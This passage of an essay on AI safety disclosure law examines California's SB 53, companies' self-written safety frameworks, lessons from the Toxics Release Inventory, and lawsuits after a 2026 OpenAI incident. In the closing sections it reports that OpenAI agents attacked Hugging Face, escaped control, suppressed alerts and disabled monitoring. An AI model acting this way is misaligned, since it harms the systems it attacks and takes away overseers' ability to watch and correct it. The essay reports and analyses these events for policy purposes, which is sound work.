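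The report's introduction also says that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards" for a High model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes this phrase in its case against the company. OpenAI could answer that it meant the safeguards against hackers misusing the model, but a customer who read only the introduction would probably have assumed that OpenAI had activated every safeguard the framework required.

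The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

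SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a framework and a report on the model, so a small nonprofit could compare the two within days and raise a serious question in its complaint. But outsiders couldn't settle that question without OpenAI's test results, its internal discussions of what the clause meant, and a state official willing to demand both.

### When a company writes the standard

SB 53 mostly holds a company to rules it wrote itself. According to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change when it needs to, and not violate the plan or lie about it.

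Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every frontier model before release, a second promises to consider outside tests, and a third doesn't mention them. If all three release a model without an outside test, the state has a case only against the first, which made the strongest promise. A careful lawyer would advise every company to promise less or use vaguer words. SB 53 may have led companies to write more honest but less ambitious frameworks.

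A company can also revise an inconvenient promise. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but sets no standard for those reasons. Anthropic had even more freedom, because it wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California probably couldn't have enforced the pause pledge even while it was in effect.

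Auditors face the same problem as the state. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if reviewers grade a framework's promises as written, their verdict may be highly open to interpretation. One alternative is to turn each promise into controls, as companies already do for their financial accounts. For example, "We will apply appropriate safeguards to High models" might become a rule that no employee can run such a model until a named manager has confirmed that a particular monitoring system is on. An auditor can check a log to see whether employees followed the rule, although the company may still have chosen the wrong monitoring system.

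Officials could also decide who benefits from unclear wording. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. If California treated safety frameworks that way, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have hurt its case. But courts are usually more cautious about imposing penalties, and they might well read unclear wording in the company's favor.

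The fines are modest too. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties. Bad publicity, or a judge's order to change a practice, would worry a large developer more.

### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

Disclosure laws in other fields have had more time to work. The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and less than a year later a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia also had a leak. In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report how much of certain poisonous chemicals they released.

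The law applied to factories with at least ten full-time employees that handled more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The threshold was eventually 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds for using it in some other way. Each factory reported how much it had released into the air, water and ground, or sent elsewhere for disposal, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figures in a public database. The law didn't require any factory to release less.

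Some companies responded before any figures were public. In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. When the EPA published the first reports in 1989, newspapers printed lists of the worst polluters. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The disclosures seem to have prompted these cuts through press coverage and falling share prices.

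Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half over roughly the first decade. Campaigners for disclosure often cite this decline, but researchers have several reasons to doubt that disclosure caused all of it, or that actual releases fell as much as reported ones.

Over the same period, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, some states passed their own laws on toxic chemicals, and the EPA persuaded many companies to join a voluntary programme to cut 17 of the substances. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling.

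The factories also supplied the numbers themselves, and the law let them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A new estimation method could therefore produce a large reported cut without any change in actual releases. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the readings didn't always show the large reductions companies had claimed.

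The reporting threshold also made releases appear to fall more than they did. If a factory cut its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds a year to 9,500, it no longer had to report, so all its releases of that solvent disappeared from the total even though most of them continued. Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Similar gaps are likely in AI reporting. Developers choose their own tests and report their own results. They can also affect whether a duty applies by how they classify a model, as Google did when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and OpenAI did when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. AI reporting also lacks a common unit like pounds of solvent. Readers could add up a factory's releases and compare them with last year's, but two developers' safety reports may describe different tests of different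 dangers.

### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared the toxics inventory with many other disclosure rules in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions that people and companies already make. People have to care about the information, understand it, get it when they are choosing, and have a real alternative. The company then has to notice what it gains or loses from their choices, and be able to improve at a cost it can bear.

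Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles meet nearly all these conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have displayed a letter grade near the door. Customers can understand a C immediately and eat elsewhere, and the owner can notice the lost business and clean the kitchen. An early study found that hygiene scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, but researchers who later re-examined the hospital figures doubted the drop in hospital visits.

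AI safety reports meet far fewer of these conditions. Hardly anyone reads one before using a chatbot. A customer who did read one and objected to a model's hacking skills could switch to a competitor's model with similar skills, but would be no safer. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt aren't choosing between AI products.

Business customers may be better readers of disclosures, because they ask suppliers detailed questions and sign large contracts. The three highest scorers on the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, as Fung, Graham and Weil's account would predict. But business customers mostly want to know whether a model will leak their data or break copyright law, and they have little more reason than anyone else to pay for a lower risk of human extinction.

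Legislators, regulators and journalists are therefore the readers who matter most for frontier safety. They can put pressure on a company even though they aren't choosing between chatbots. A campaign should probably name the official or reporter who will use a disclosure before asking a company to write it.

### Reassurance or evidence

Critics of disclosure demands worry that the reports work mainly as advertising. When The Midas Project graded the Seoul signatories, Jimmy Pham warned against letting companies profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" they don't keep. Wang and colleagues also thought a public commitment could make a company look responsible even if it changed nothing. A long report full of graphs may reassure a minister who doesn't know that the tests can't detect the danger that matters.

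Defenders reply that a published statement can be used against the company that made it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, soon tested this. On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) repeatedly quotes OpenAI's own account of the incident, including its admission that it had run the models without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

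The letter described in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including anything about earlier break-ins, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. It also asked the company to stop all internal tests that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The attorneys general based their demand for this small pause largely on facts that OpenAI and others had made public. The office presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but the letter didn't ask OpenAI to hand over any information.

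Besides OpenAI's disclosures, they relied on Hugging Face's technical report and on Reuters, whose sources described disconnected monitoring systems and an agent that had left notes on escaping OpenAI's controls. OpenAI didn't know what its models had done until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A disclosure law can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. To learn about such incidents, regulators need better monitoring inside the company, or victims and employees who speak up.

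California went further, opening an investigation in August and serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The office also says OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

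If that figure is right, the most alarming fact in the case came from a state investigation, not a published report. The published reports still helped. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls on its experiments while ignoring its own internal policies, and that charge depends on having the promises in writing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson relied on much the same kind of document, listing the company's publications since July as proof that it had been open about the problem.

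This could discourage other companies from being candid. A developer that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes the results gives the state more material for a lawsuit than one that looks less closely. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A legal duty to report would reduce the advantage of silence, though only for incidents that companies detect. Suing several companies at once would also reduce it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and opens with press reports of agents acting without human control.

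California's case rests on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These laws are much older than SB 53 and apply whether or not a company has written a good safety framework. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which would cost it far more than a $1 million fine.
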